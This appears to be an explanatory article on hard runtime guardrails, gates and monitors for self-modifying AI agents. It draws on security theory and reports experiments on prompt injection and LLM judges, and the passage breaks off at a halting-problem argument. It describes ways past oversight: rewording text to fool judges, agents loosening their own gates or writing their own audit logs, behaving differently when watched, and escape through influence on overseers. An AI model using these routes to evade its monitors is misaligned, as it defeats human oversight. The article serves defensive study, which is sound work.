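# Hard runtime guardrails against self-modifying AI agents

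## What a hard runtime guardrail is and what it is meant to prevent

A hard runtime guardrail is a restriction on an AI agent that software or hardware outside the agent enforces while the agent runs, regardless of the model's output. Researchers and engineers have proposed such guardrails mainly for agents that can change their own instructions, code or training, or that can acquire computing power and access rights nobody gave them. They worry that these changes could happen faster than the people responsible for noticing them can keep track.

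A hard guardrail, unlike an instruction in a prompt, does not depend on the model's obedience. A developer can write in a coding agent's prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work, that the agent must not edit its own configuration, but this protects the configuration only if the model follows the instruction. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent's commands to a workspace where they may write freely, but the agent's own configuration folder inside that workspace, with everything beneath it, stays read-only. An attempt to write there fails, whether the model misread its instructions or text on a malicious web page steered it towards the edit.

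### Agents, guardrails and gates

Here, an agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools such as a file editor, a browser or a command line. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. $\theta_t$ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. $\Sigma_t$ stands for the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code. They use a separate symbol, $X_t$, for temporary state such as a half-finished plan, which the agent usually drops when a task ends. Self-modification means a lasting change to the pair, so revising a plan halfway through a task doesn't count.

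A soft guardrail, such as a prompt instruction or a trained refusal, works only if the model complies with it. The Protocol Institute's *Constitutional software* offers a test for hard guardrails. A guardrail is hard only if a wholly compromised agent that is trying to cause the harm could not succeed. Many coding agents load a file of plain-English rules at startup. The file looks like configuration, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that its enforcement relies on the model's compliance. The file is therefore a soft guardrail, like the prompt.

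Most hard limits on an agent's actions take the form of a gate, a component that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines a gate as a computable function that takes the actions already carried out, the proposed action, and scores between 0 and 1 from any automated judges, and returns allow, block, or a substitute action. The gate has to decide before an irreversible action goes through, so a spending cap that rejects the next call once the budget is gone is a gate, but a monthly invoice is not, because it arrives after the money is spent. A gate can err by letting a forbidden action through (a miss) or by stopping a permitted one (a false block).

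### Roots in the security of shared computers

The design predates AI agents by half a century. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer at the same time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a user might write hostile programs, and judged the operating systems of the day, at 100,000 instructions or more, too large to check for flaws. He proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may reach. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test.

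Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned these ideas into general design principles in a 1975 paper (key page reproduced in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). They called Anderson's second condition complete mediation, which for an agent means that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. Another principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is now usually called default-deny, which means that the system refuses everything the rules do not expressly permit. They favored it because its mistakes are easier to notice. A missing permission blocks a legitimate request and the user soon complains, whereas a missing prohibition allows forbidden access that may go unnoticed in normal use.

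*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these principles to present-day agents almost unchanged. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a concrete design in which a checking program sits between the model and its tools. The program is the only route to the tools, and it runs as a separate process whose rules the agent cannot edit. Its four layers of checks are deterministic, so engineers can test each alone. Whether it is the only route depends on the installation as well as the program, because a second route to the tools would let the agent bypass the checks.

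Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three conditions. This is plausible, since other text can override the rules, nothing forces the model to consult them, and nobody can test a large model exhaustively. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in deployed agents. They found that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing, including resource quotas and audit records that the audited program cannot alter.

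Commercial sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual for the feature in its coding agent Claude Code, describes operating-system limits on shell commands and on every process those commands start. The agent's built-in file tools go through a separate permission system instead. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, though an administrator can make this failure a hard stop. The sandbox therefore does not provide complete mediation by itself, and its default is not safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

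A second idea from the same years, confinement, fits self-modifying agents less well. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. He observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself, and hard guardrails rest on the same idea. He added that any untrusted program a confined program calls must also be confined, a rule that applies directly to agents that start other agents. But he began from the requirement that a confined program be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next, and an agent that keeps notes does not meet it.

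Writers on AI later adopted the vocabulary and widened the aim. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) defines containment of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, as preventing it from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping testers' observations of it trustworthy. Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms and called for reliable sandboxing software for programs of every level of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted such controls only as a supplement to giving a system the right goals. The engineering literature of 2026 mostly sets goals aside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumptions about its behaviour.

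### What an agent can change, and how it can grow

Self-modification can reach four levels of an agent.

- Memory and instructions: a coding agent writes in its notes file how to run a project's tests, and the next session loads the note.
- Scaffold code: an agent whose jobs keep timing out edits the script that controls its retries, or writes itself a new tool.
- Weights: an agent with access to a training service collects transcripts of its own successes and trains its model further on them.
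- The successor model: an agent that maintains a company's software changes the line naming the model that will run it from tomorrow.

None of these is sinister in itself. The notes file is a selling point of current products, and a developer may well have asked for the other three. Ren and colleagues observe that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, and that they stay explicit and open to inspection, whereas training absorbs a change into the weights. So the changes that people can read are also the ones that can happen most often. Switching to a successor model is an awkward case, because the edit may be one readable line while its effects are as hard to inspect as those of a full retraining.

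Autonomous growth is a gain in capability, permissions, computing resources or number of copies that no person authorised. An agent can grow without rewriting anything. It might install a downloaded add-on that lets it operate a database. If asked to tidy a shared drive, it might change a sharing setting, which lets its account edit the payroll folder. It might also rent a second cloud server to finish a job overnight, or split a task among ten helper agents that each start ten more. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that helpers inherit their parent's permissions, so adding helpers also spreads access.

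The Protocol Institute lists a matching limit for most of these. Access tokens that expire after five to fifteen minutes keep permissions from accumulating, and a ceiling on spending and call rate, checked before each call, stops runaway loops and uncontrolled copying. Installing an add-on is harder to limit this way because it costs almost nothing and may need no new permission. A rule has to name it specifically, or a default-deny gate has to leave it off its list of allowed actions.

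### Two ways to escape notice

Advocates of hard limits speak of change "beyond human detection", a phrase that covers two situations. In one, the people watching cannot see the change. An update to the weights changes a vast array of numbers that no reviewer can interpret. Records may not help either, because the agent writes its own audit log, a problem that Li and colleagues say has no precedent in operating systems. Lampson noticed a version of this problem in 1973. A program that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, but one that leaks data generally leaves no sign.

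In the other situation, people can see everything the agents do, but nobody can keep up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports figures that OpenAI published in September 2026. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agent effort was below the human total. Asking people to approve each step does not solve the problem. Anthropic warns in its manual of "approval fatigue", in which users who click "approve" repeatedly pay less attention to what they are approving.

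The two situations call for different limits. If an agent makes more changes than reviewers can read, a guardrail can cap the rate of change or hold each change until someone has read it. If reviewers can't interpret a change to the agent's weights, slowing it down doesn't help. The guardrail must then block the change or confine the altered agent to a test environment until reviewers have learned from its behaviour what they can't learn from its weights.

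### The argument in premises

The case for hard runtime guardrails can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents can change themselves.
2. Human review is slower than the change.
3. Training alone does not guarantee that an agent complies with its limits.
4. A limit outside the agent does not depend on the agent's goodwill.
5. Therefore people should impose limits outside the agent.

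Product manuals and demonstrations are enough to establish the first premise for memory and scaffold code. For weights and successor models, whether the premise holds depends on the agent's access, and controlled experiments are needed to show what agents do with that access.

Testing the second premise requires data on workload and on how long problems go unnoticed, so incident reports are valuable. OpenAI's 3.1 figure offers some support, but it counts research work of every sort rather than changes that agents made to themselves. Anthropic provided more relevant evidence when it reported that, as of May 2026, its Claude models generated more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases, and that reviewing AI-written code had become a new bottleneck. One possible reply is that the reviewer need not be human. OpenAI already lets users route approval requests to a second agent, which blocks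 the action if the review breaks down. This removes the delay but requires trusting another model, so the argument then depends on the third premise instead.

The most direct evidence on that premise comes from experiments that compare a rule stated as text with the same rule enforced as a boundary. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), four models worked under six data-handling rules, once with the rules in the prompt alone and once with an outside boundary added. The boundary lowered every model's failure rate, by between 32.4 and 49.3 percentage points. In a further experiment on Claude Sonnet alone, the failure rate without the boundary was 59.5% when the prompt left out the rules and 61.9% when it included them, so the text made no visible difference. With the boundary, the rate fell to 1% or less in both cases. The comparison somewhat favours the boundary,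 because a run also counted as a failure if protected data merely reached the model, which a filter can stop and a prompt hardly can. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test with a simpler measure, the share of tool calls that were unauthorised. That share was 48.5 to 68.5% under prompt-only control, 4 to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and zero when a filter hid the other tools from the agent.

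Soft guardrails did better in other tests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested models on 100 office email scenarios, with and without an explicit instruction that outside correspondence needed the principal's approval. With the instruction, the violation rate fell from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2, from 34% to zero for GPT-5.4, and from 6% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models may be getting better at following such instructions. Still, zero violations in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would be a lot for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, and it would fall short of the guarantee in the premise.

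*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that the success of soft guardrails varied with the model, the type of attack and the attacker's effort, and it recommends measuring that success again for each model. An agent that rewrites itself may in effect become a new model after every rewrite, in which case earlier measurements would no longer apply. However, most of this evidence comes from security tests of data leaks and misused tools, not from tests of agents trying to modify themselves.

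The fourth premise is close to true by definition, but it is doubtful whether a given installation fits the definition. Formal results can establish which rules a gate could enforce at all, but finding out whether real gates hold takes audits and incident records. According to the Protocol Institute, the policy and the off-switch must lie outside anything the agent can write to; otherwise the premise fails. This condition is demanding for a self-modifying agent, which is built to write to its own surroundings. Even a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill can still depend on the foresight of whoever wrote it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its users intended.

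Concluding that a hard limit "should" be imposed also requires weighing its costs, which the first four premises do not address. The boundary that cut failures for all four models under the data-handling rules also made some of the requested jobs impossible. How many lost jobs a hard limit is worth depends on how bad the prevented outcome would have been. The trade-offs have been measured, but the evidence about rare, severe harms is expert judgement. The premises are also compatible with using training and outside limits together. They support putting a limit outside the agent, but they do not show that a limit fixed today will still fit the agent after it has changed.

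## Which rules a runtime gate can enforce in theory

A gate can use the agent's past actions to decide whether to allow a proposed one, but it has no record of what the agent will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Most known limits on gates come from one of these two gaps.

### Monitors that can only watch and halt

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation becomes recognisable at a definite point in a finite sequence of actions. In symbols, let $P$ be the set of infinite action sequences that the rule permits. Then $P$ is a safety property if every forbidden sequence $x$ has an opening stretch of some length $n$ that no continuation $y$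 can put right:

$$x \notin P \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists n\;\forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

Computer scientists call that opening stretch a bad prefix.

One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor that enforces this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message. Any run that breaks the rule does so at one identifiable send.

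He also classified three familiar kinds of security policy. Access control, which restricts who may do what to which object, consists of safety properties because the violation is the forbidden operation itself. Availability is not a safety property if it means that nobody waits forever for a resource, because any wait so far might still end. Information flow restricts what an observer can infer from a program's behaviour, which depends on what the program would have done had its secrets been different, and a monitor watching one run cannot see that.

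A runtime monitor can't enforce every safety property. The rule "nobody waits longer than a minute" is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Nor can it enforce a rule that a person must review every self-edit within 24 hours, because it can't make the reviewer do the review. It can refuse all further edits once 24 hours have passed without a review, which is a different rule and perhaps a more useful one.

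Schneider warned that the ban on sending works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of those may lie deep inside the system. A ban on self-modification similarly requires listing every route by which an agent can alter its own later behaviour, from notes files to the line that names its model.

### Monitors that can hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor more ways to intervene. Their edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or hold an action back and release it later. They judged monitors by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Transparency is needed because a monitor that blocks everything would still be sound.

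The worked example is a market where a customer who takes apples must pay for them, either before or after taking them. If the customer takes five apples before paying, the automaton holds that action back. If the customer then pays for five, it releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and drops the purchase. A monitor that can only halt must decide before it knows whether the customer will pay. If it allows the customer to take the apples, payment may never come, and if it halts, it may stop an honest customer.

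An edit automaton can use the same method to enforce any computable rule about single runs, provided the runs are finite. It holds back every action until the history complies, then releases them all. This extra power depends on being able to delay actions. If the monitor has to pass on each action of a compliant run before it looks at the next, and the program may attempt actions in any order, edit automata can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues regard this stricter standard as the usual one for interactive programs, which need the result of one action before they can continue. Agents mostly work this way. For example, a coding agent reads the output of a test before it decides what to edit.

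Some self-modifications can be held until they have been checked. For example, an agent's rewrite of its own control code can stay in a separate branch until the tests have run and a reviewer has approved it, and discarding it does no harm. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for shell commands by running each one in a disposable layer over the file system and keeping the changes only if the policy permits them. But nobody can take back a payment or a copy of the weights that has reached someone else's server.

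### Gates for agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?*, by Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University (July 2026), presents a theory of tool-using agents centred on irreversible actions. In this theory, a gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it leaves a fully compliant stream of proposals unchanged at every step, so it cannot delay compliant actions.

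The main theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish permitted histories from forbidden ones. The memory may include a fixed number of states, registers that store data such as an account name, and counters. The theorem also assumes that the gate has the correct facts it needs to evaluate an action.

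For one half of the proof, suppose that a rule is a safety property. A gate can then enforce it by tracking the history and refusing exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. For the other half, suppose that the rule is not a safety property. Then some forbidden sequence never contains a bad prefix, so at every step the agent might still be on a permitted course. A transparent gate must therefore allow each next action. It ends up allowing the whole forbidden sequence, so it is not sound. Making random decisions or replacing actions with safer ones doesn't remove this limit, although a good substitute may inconvenience the user less than a refusal.

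Ray shows that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, using a two-action example in which a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must decide immediately. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, and if it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money is already gone. For the same reason, a gate cannot enforce a rule that an independent evaluation must eventually follow every retraining of the agent if the retrained model goes straight into use.

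Designers can often get around this by requiring the check before the action instead of after it. "No new weights go live without an earlier evaluation" is a safety property, because a violation happens at the moment the weights go live. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object. Existing monitoring software can determine whether such a rule has been violated.

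### A weekly cap on computing, step by step

Suppose an agent may use at most 500 GPU-hours a week, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The gate keeps a running total $s$, which starts at 0, and allows a request for $v$ GPU-hours only if $s + v \le 500$.

1. The agent asks for 200 hours. The total would be 200, so the gate allows the request and sets $s = 200$.
2. The agent asks for 250 hours. The total would be 450, so the gate allows this too and sets $s = 450$.
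3. The agent asks for 100 hours. The total would be 550, so the gate refuses. The total stays at 450, because a blocked request uses nothing.

A later request for 50 hours would pass and bring the total to exactly 500. The cap is a safety property because the agent cannot undo an overspend, and the gate needs only one counter to tell which histories are permitted. Each new week, the gate opens a new counter labelled with that week, and the label must come from a clock that the agent cannot set. The counter adds up only the hours that requests declare, so the computing cluster must also end each job when its declared hours run out.

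Quotas often apply to each account separately, so three accounts with 500 hours each can use 1,500 hours in total. An agent that can open new accounts has no limit on its total, even if every account stays within its cap. The designer can add a single quota covering all accounts, or cap the number of accounts. A cap of four accounts, for example, would limit the total to 2,000 hours. Likewise, a spending cap on each helper agent limits total spending only if something also limits the number of helpers.

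### Checking the rules themselves

A mistake in one condition can leave a rule that never applies, so engineers will want to check whether their rules can ever block anything. This is a different problem from enforcement, because a gate can enforce a rule by evaluating one condition per action even if no tool could analyse the language the rule is written in.

Ray proves that a tool can analyse rule sets in which counters only go up, each condition compares one counter with a fixed number, and the rule for one account never depends on another account. Spending caps and "send nothing after the user revokes access" both fit this description. The analysis stays finite for two reasons. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so if the cap is 500, the tool can treat every total above 500 alike. The tool also needs to examine only one account, because each account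 follows the same rule independently. The memory the tool needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though the running time may grow much faster.

If a rule set has two counters that can increase and decrease, and its conditions can test them for zero, no tool can determine for every such rule set whether it will ever block something. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule set that blocks something exactly when a given program halts, and no procedure can predict halting for every program.

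Rules about current use tend to be harder to check automatically, because the number of machines in use and the number of helpers running both rise and fall. The same applies to a rule that an agent may not get more than 20 edits ahead of its reviewers, because it compares two counters. The gate can enforce that rule with one subtraction per edit. A tool could also check this particular rule by going through the 21 possible gaps, but if a rule language allows such comparisons freely, an automatic check is no longer guaranteed to work.

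### Rules that need judgement

A gate can read the number of hours in a request, but it can't determine by counting whether an edit weakens oversight. For example, an edit that removes a logging command may hide the agent's actions from its reviewers, or it may just delete a duplicate. To enforce rules like this, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, that reads the proposed action and returns a risk score. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold.

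The miss rate $\beta$ is the share of forbidden actions that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses and increases false blocks. Each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no gate using the same information can get below this curve, however elaborate its software. More information can lower the curve. A judge that sees an edit and the conversation that led to it may do better than one that sees only the edit, if it uses the conversation well.

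Small miss rates add up. If an agent makes $H$ forbidden proposals and the judge misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H.$$

If a judge has a 1% chance of missing each forbidden proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one in 200 is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the judge could miss only about one forbidden proposal in 3,900.

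The 87% figure assumes a persistent agent whose 200 proposals are all forbidden. If each proposal had only a 1% chance of being forbidden, the risk over 200 proposals would be about 2%. The figure also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Resubmitting an identical edit doesn't help an agent if the judge always gives it the same score, but varying the edit after each refusal may help considerably.

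Engineers can use conformal risk control to choose a threshold that guarantees the expected share of runs with a missed forbidden action is at most a target risk $\delta$, whatever the distribution of the scores. They have the judge score $n$ examples of forbidden actions and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a run of $H$ steps, they set the threshold at the score in position $(n+1)\delta/H$, rounded down.

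The guarantee is an average over runs and over possible sets of examples, so a particular installation may do worse. It also requires the examples to be statistically interchangeable with the forbidden actions the agent will later propose, which is a strong assumption because the agent will have changed by then. A 5% target over 200 steps would take at least 3,999 examples of forbidden self-edits. With fewer, the position would fall below 1, so there would be no usable threshold and the gate would block everything. Calibrating on whole runs instead of single steps removes the division by $H$, but then the whole runs have to be interchangeable.

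### How 23 judges performed

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The instructions were 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant. The judges included small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. The probability that a judge scored a random forbidden instruction above a random permitted one ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Larger models were not reliably better.

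At that level of accuracy, calibrating the gates to a low miss rate made them block many permitted items. With a 5% target, every gate blocked everything, because each calibration used half of the 35 forbidden items and the formula needs at least 19. With a 10% target, the reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of forbidden items but blocked 78% of permitted ones. With a 20% target, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the statistical upper bound was 26.4%, too high to confirm that it met the target. Of the 92 combinations of judge and target, 24 blocked everything and only 26 had an upper bound within the target.

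A judge in a real gate might do better, because these judges saw only the instructions. Without context, a planted request to pay a bill can look the same as a genuine one. In a side experiment, Ray gave judges pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the user or an untrusted source had asked for them. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised action higher in 116 of 123 pairs, while one with half a billion scored both actions equally in every pair. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

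The calibration guarantee doesn't cover deliberate deception of the judge. When Ray slightly altered the text that the judges read, without changing the underlying item, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the three with no clear rise. Exact rules such as a spending cap don't use a judge, so the alteration doesn't affect them.

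Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, which scores on a fixed list of items cannot measure. Ray therefore ran a live agent through 949 test episodes once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
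| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate looks better against attacks mainly because it blocked so much. In a further set of 389 paired episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate, but five succeeded only with it, because a refusal had led the agent to try something else. To find out how a gated agent will behave, one therefore has to run it with the gate in place.

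### Sorting rules against self-modification

We can use these results to sort the rules people might want to impose on a self-modifying agent. The exact results assume complete mediation, meaning that the gate sees every relevant action.

| Sample rule | Can a gate state it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never writes to the folder that holds the gate's rules | Exactly | The violation is a single operation |
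| All accounts together use at most 500 GPU-hours a week | Exactly | One counter and a trusted clock suffice |
| No training run starts after a person revokes access | Exactly | The gate remembers one yes-or-no fact |
| No new model goes live unless a person has approved that exact file | Exactly | The gate compares the file with a list of approvals |
| No edit weakens oversight | Only with a fallible judge | The answer depends on what the edit means |
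| No note in memory encourages later sessions to avoid review | Only with a fallible judge | Similar wording can be harmless |
| Every self-edit eventually gets a review | No | Any delay so far might still end |
| The agent edits itself in the same way whether or not it believes anyone is watching | No | The violation lies in the difference between two runs |

The last rule has the same form as Schneider's information-flow policies. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule, because no single run breaks the rule by itself. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant may reveal which times are free but not why the others are taken. It offers one free slot if the busy period is an ordinary meeting and a different one if it is a confidential interview.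 Either offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing them shows that the assistant's choice depends on why the time is taken.

They then gave this case to nine language models. Judging one action at a time, eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked something in three. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and the other in 17. So the difficulty lies mostly in what information the gate has. To check an agent that might behave better under observation, testers could run it twice on the same task and vary only the signs that someone is watching, but this would be an audit done outside the gate.

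Other rules that a gate cannot enforce have close substitutes that it can. "Every self-edit eventually gets a review" can become "no further self-edit while 20 await review". "Install only tools that will never touch the payroll folder" can become "block any installed tool that tries to touch the payroll folder". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program in advance, but the substitute only requires the gate to watch the tool as it runs.

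A designer can also replace a judge with an exact rule, such as requiring human approval for any edit to the logging and permission files. This rule delays harmless edits to those files until someone reviews them, and it misses edits elsewhere that weaken oversight in unexpected ways. It also leaves the reviewer to judge whether each edit is acceptable. Ray's results cover human approval only if the reviewer never approves a forbidden action. A reviewer with an independent 1% chance of missing each bad edit has the same 87% chance of approving at least one out of 200.

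## Whether a fixed limit can hold a system that changes itself

The argument for limits fixed in advance requires that every effect an agent has on the outside world pass through a layer of software or hardware, and that the agent be unable to write to that layer. Let $L$ be the set of action sequences that the layer lets out. The definition of $L$ does not depend on the agent's weights or scaffold, so an agent that rewrites itself may pick a different sequence but still has to pick from $L$. If the layer blocks payments above 100 dollars, the agent cannot make a payment of 101 dollars, however much it improves itself. The argument holds even for changes to the weights that no reviewer can interpret.

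Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a fixed check can work in a small case. An agent has to learn a hidden rule by asking a teacher about particular numbers. The rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and answers yes if the sum is odd. The agent may keep rewriting the program that chooses its questions, but a protected check stands between that program and the teacher. If earlier answers already settle a proposed question, the check replaces it with one from a prepared list. For example, the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6, so if the agent has asked about 3 and 5 and then proposes 6, the check asks about 1 instead. The agent always learns a rule that is right for every number after at most three questions, however badly it rewrites its question-choosing program. The proof assumes that the check stays fixed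 and that someone knows beforehand that only the last three digits matter. Lu shows that no general procedure can extract that sort of knowledge from arbitrary program code.

### Testing the two conditions

The first condition is complete mediation, and self-modification makes it harder to meet. A designer can list an agent's routes to the outside world and guard each one, but the agent may later add another by writing itself a new tool. The condition is more likely to hold if the agent's process starts with no route except the one through the layer, because a new tool then inherits the same confinement.

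The second condition has to cover indirect writing too. At a company whose agents write most of the code, an agent may write the next version of the layer unless the company keeps agents away from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this condition gate integrity. A gate on an agent's self-edits gives a guarantee only if the gate never changes, or if every permitted change to it preserves the same limit. Otherwise, an agent that scores better under a looser limit has a reason to loosen it. Guarding the gate with a second gate raises the same problem, which Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved. In practice, enforcing the limit outside the agent ends the regress, as long as the people who maintain the external system are careful about what they install.

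Even when both conditions hold, the argument leaves out four things.

- **Flaws in the layer.** $L$ contains whatever the layer really lets out, which may be more than its designer intended. A flaw that was beyond the agent last year may be within its reach after a year of improvement.
- **Influence on the people who set the rules.** These people can change $L$, and they read what the agent writes. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his keepers, and expected that the prisoner's helpful advice would sooner or later set him free.
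- **Permitted outputs with harmful uses.** A layer that passes text will pass a computer program or a piece of financial advice, and a person may then act on it.
- **Successors run elsewhere.** Someone may copy the weights, or train another model on the agent's outputs, and run the result with no layer around it.

In the last two cases, the layer has worked exactly as its designer specified. All four problems can get worse as the agent improves, even though $L$ stays the same.

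### Limits that have to keep pace

Some limits do not refer to what the agent can do. A machine with no network connection blocks every way of sending data over a network, including those nobody has thought of yet. A default-deny gate likewise blocks a new kind of action even if nobody has identified it. Other limits contain a description of the agent or its possible misbehaviour, which can go out of date. These include lists of forbidden acts, classifiers trained on past examples, and tests of a known model.

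A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent starts with 16 kinds of action, and its repertoire doubles every month. A quarter of all kinds are harmful. Four separate designs face this agent:

- a default-deny gate that permits eight harmless kinds and never changes;
- a list of forbidden kinds that starts out complete and gains four correct entries a month;
- a classifier that misses 5% of harmful kinds on average;
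- a round of tests that covered the first 16 kinds and that nobody has repeated.

| Month | All kinds | Harmful kinds | Default-deny: harmful let through | Default-deny: harmless blocked | Forbidden list: harmful let through | Classifier: harmful let through | Tests: kinds never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 0.8 | 48 |
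| 3 | 128 | 32 | 0 | 88 | 16 | 1.6 | 112 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 0 | 184 | 44 | 3.2 | 240 |

The forbidden list keeps up for a month and then falls permanently behind, because its maintainers add entries at a steady rate while the agent's repertoire keeps doubling. The classifier looks better only because its miss rate stays at 5%, an optimistic assumption when new kinds of action look less and less like its training examples. Removing the network connection would work like the default-deny gate for any action that needs a network.

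Default-deny lets nothing harmful through, but by month four it blocks 184 of the 192 harmless kinds. The agent's owners will want to extend the list of permitted kinds, and somebody has to judge each addition, so the problem of keeping pace returns. If these reviews fall behind, the agent becomes less useful but no less safe.

The zeros in the table also depend on permitted kinds of action staying harmless in every combination. Eight kinds of action can form 32,768 different sequences of five. That number doesn't grow with the agent's repertoire, but a more capable agent can search more of the sequences for one that does damage. A default-deny list therefore also becomes less effective over time, though more slowly, unless the permitted actions are so weak that combining them achieves little.

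Tests can fall behind even when testers never stop adding to them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes testers who add one input after each self-change, so that by stage $t$ they have tested inputs 0 to $t$. He constructs an agent that, at each stage, behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all later ones. It passes every test but is never safe. He doesn't suggest that this would happen by accident, and an agent would have to be adversarial or very unlucky to follow the pattern. He also describes a problem that can arise without an adversary. If a modified agent starts work while its tests are still running, an unchecked version is acting in the meantime, and the only remedy is to pause the agent until the tests finish.

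A gate avoids both difficulties because it checks each action the agent proposes instead of a sample taken beforehand, but it still has to recognise the bad ones.

Sealing an agent off does not usefully limit its abilities either. Lu proves that an agent cannot revise itself into solving problems that are uncomputable from its fixed outside resources. But the theorem does not account for running time or memory, so it leaves room for any practical improvement, and Lu states that it does not limit how fast the agent can improve.

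### What the halting problem rules out

The best-known argument that no limit can hold comes from computability theory. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem of predicting whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

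1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checking procedure exists.
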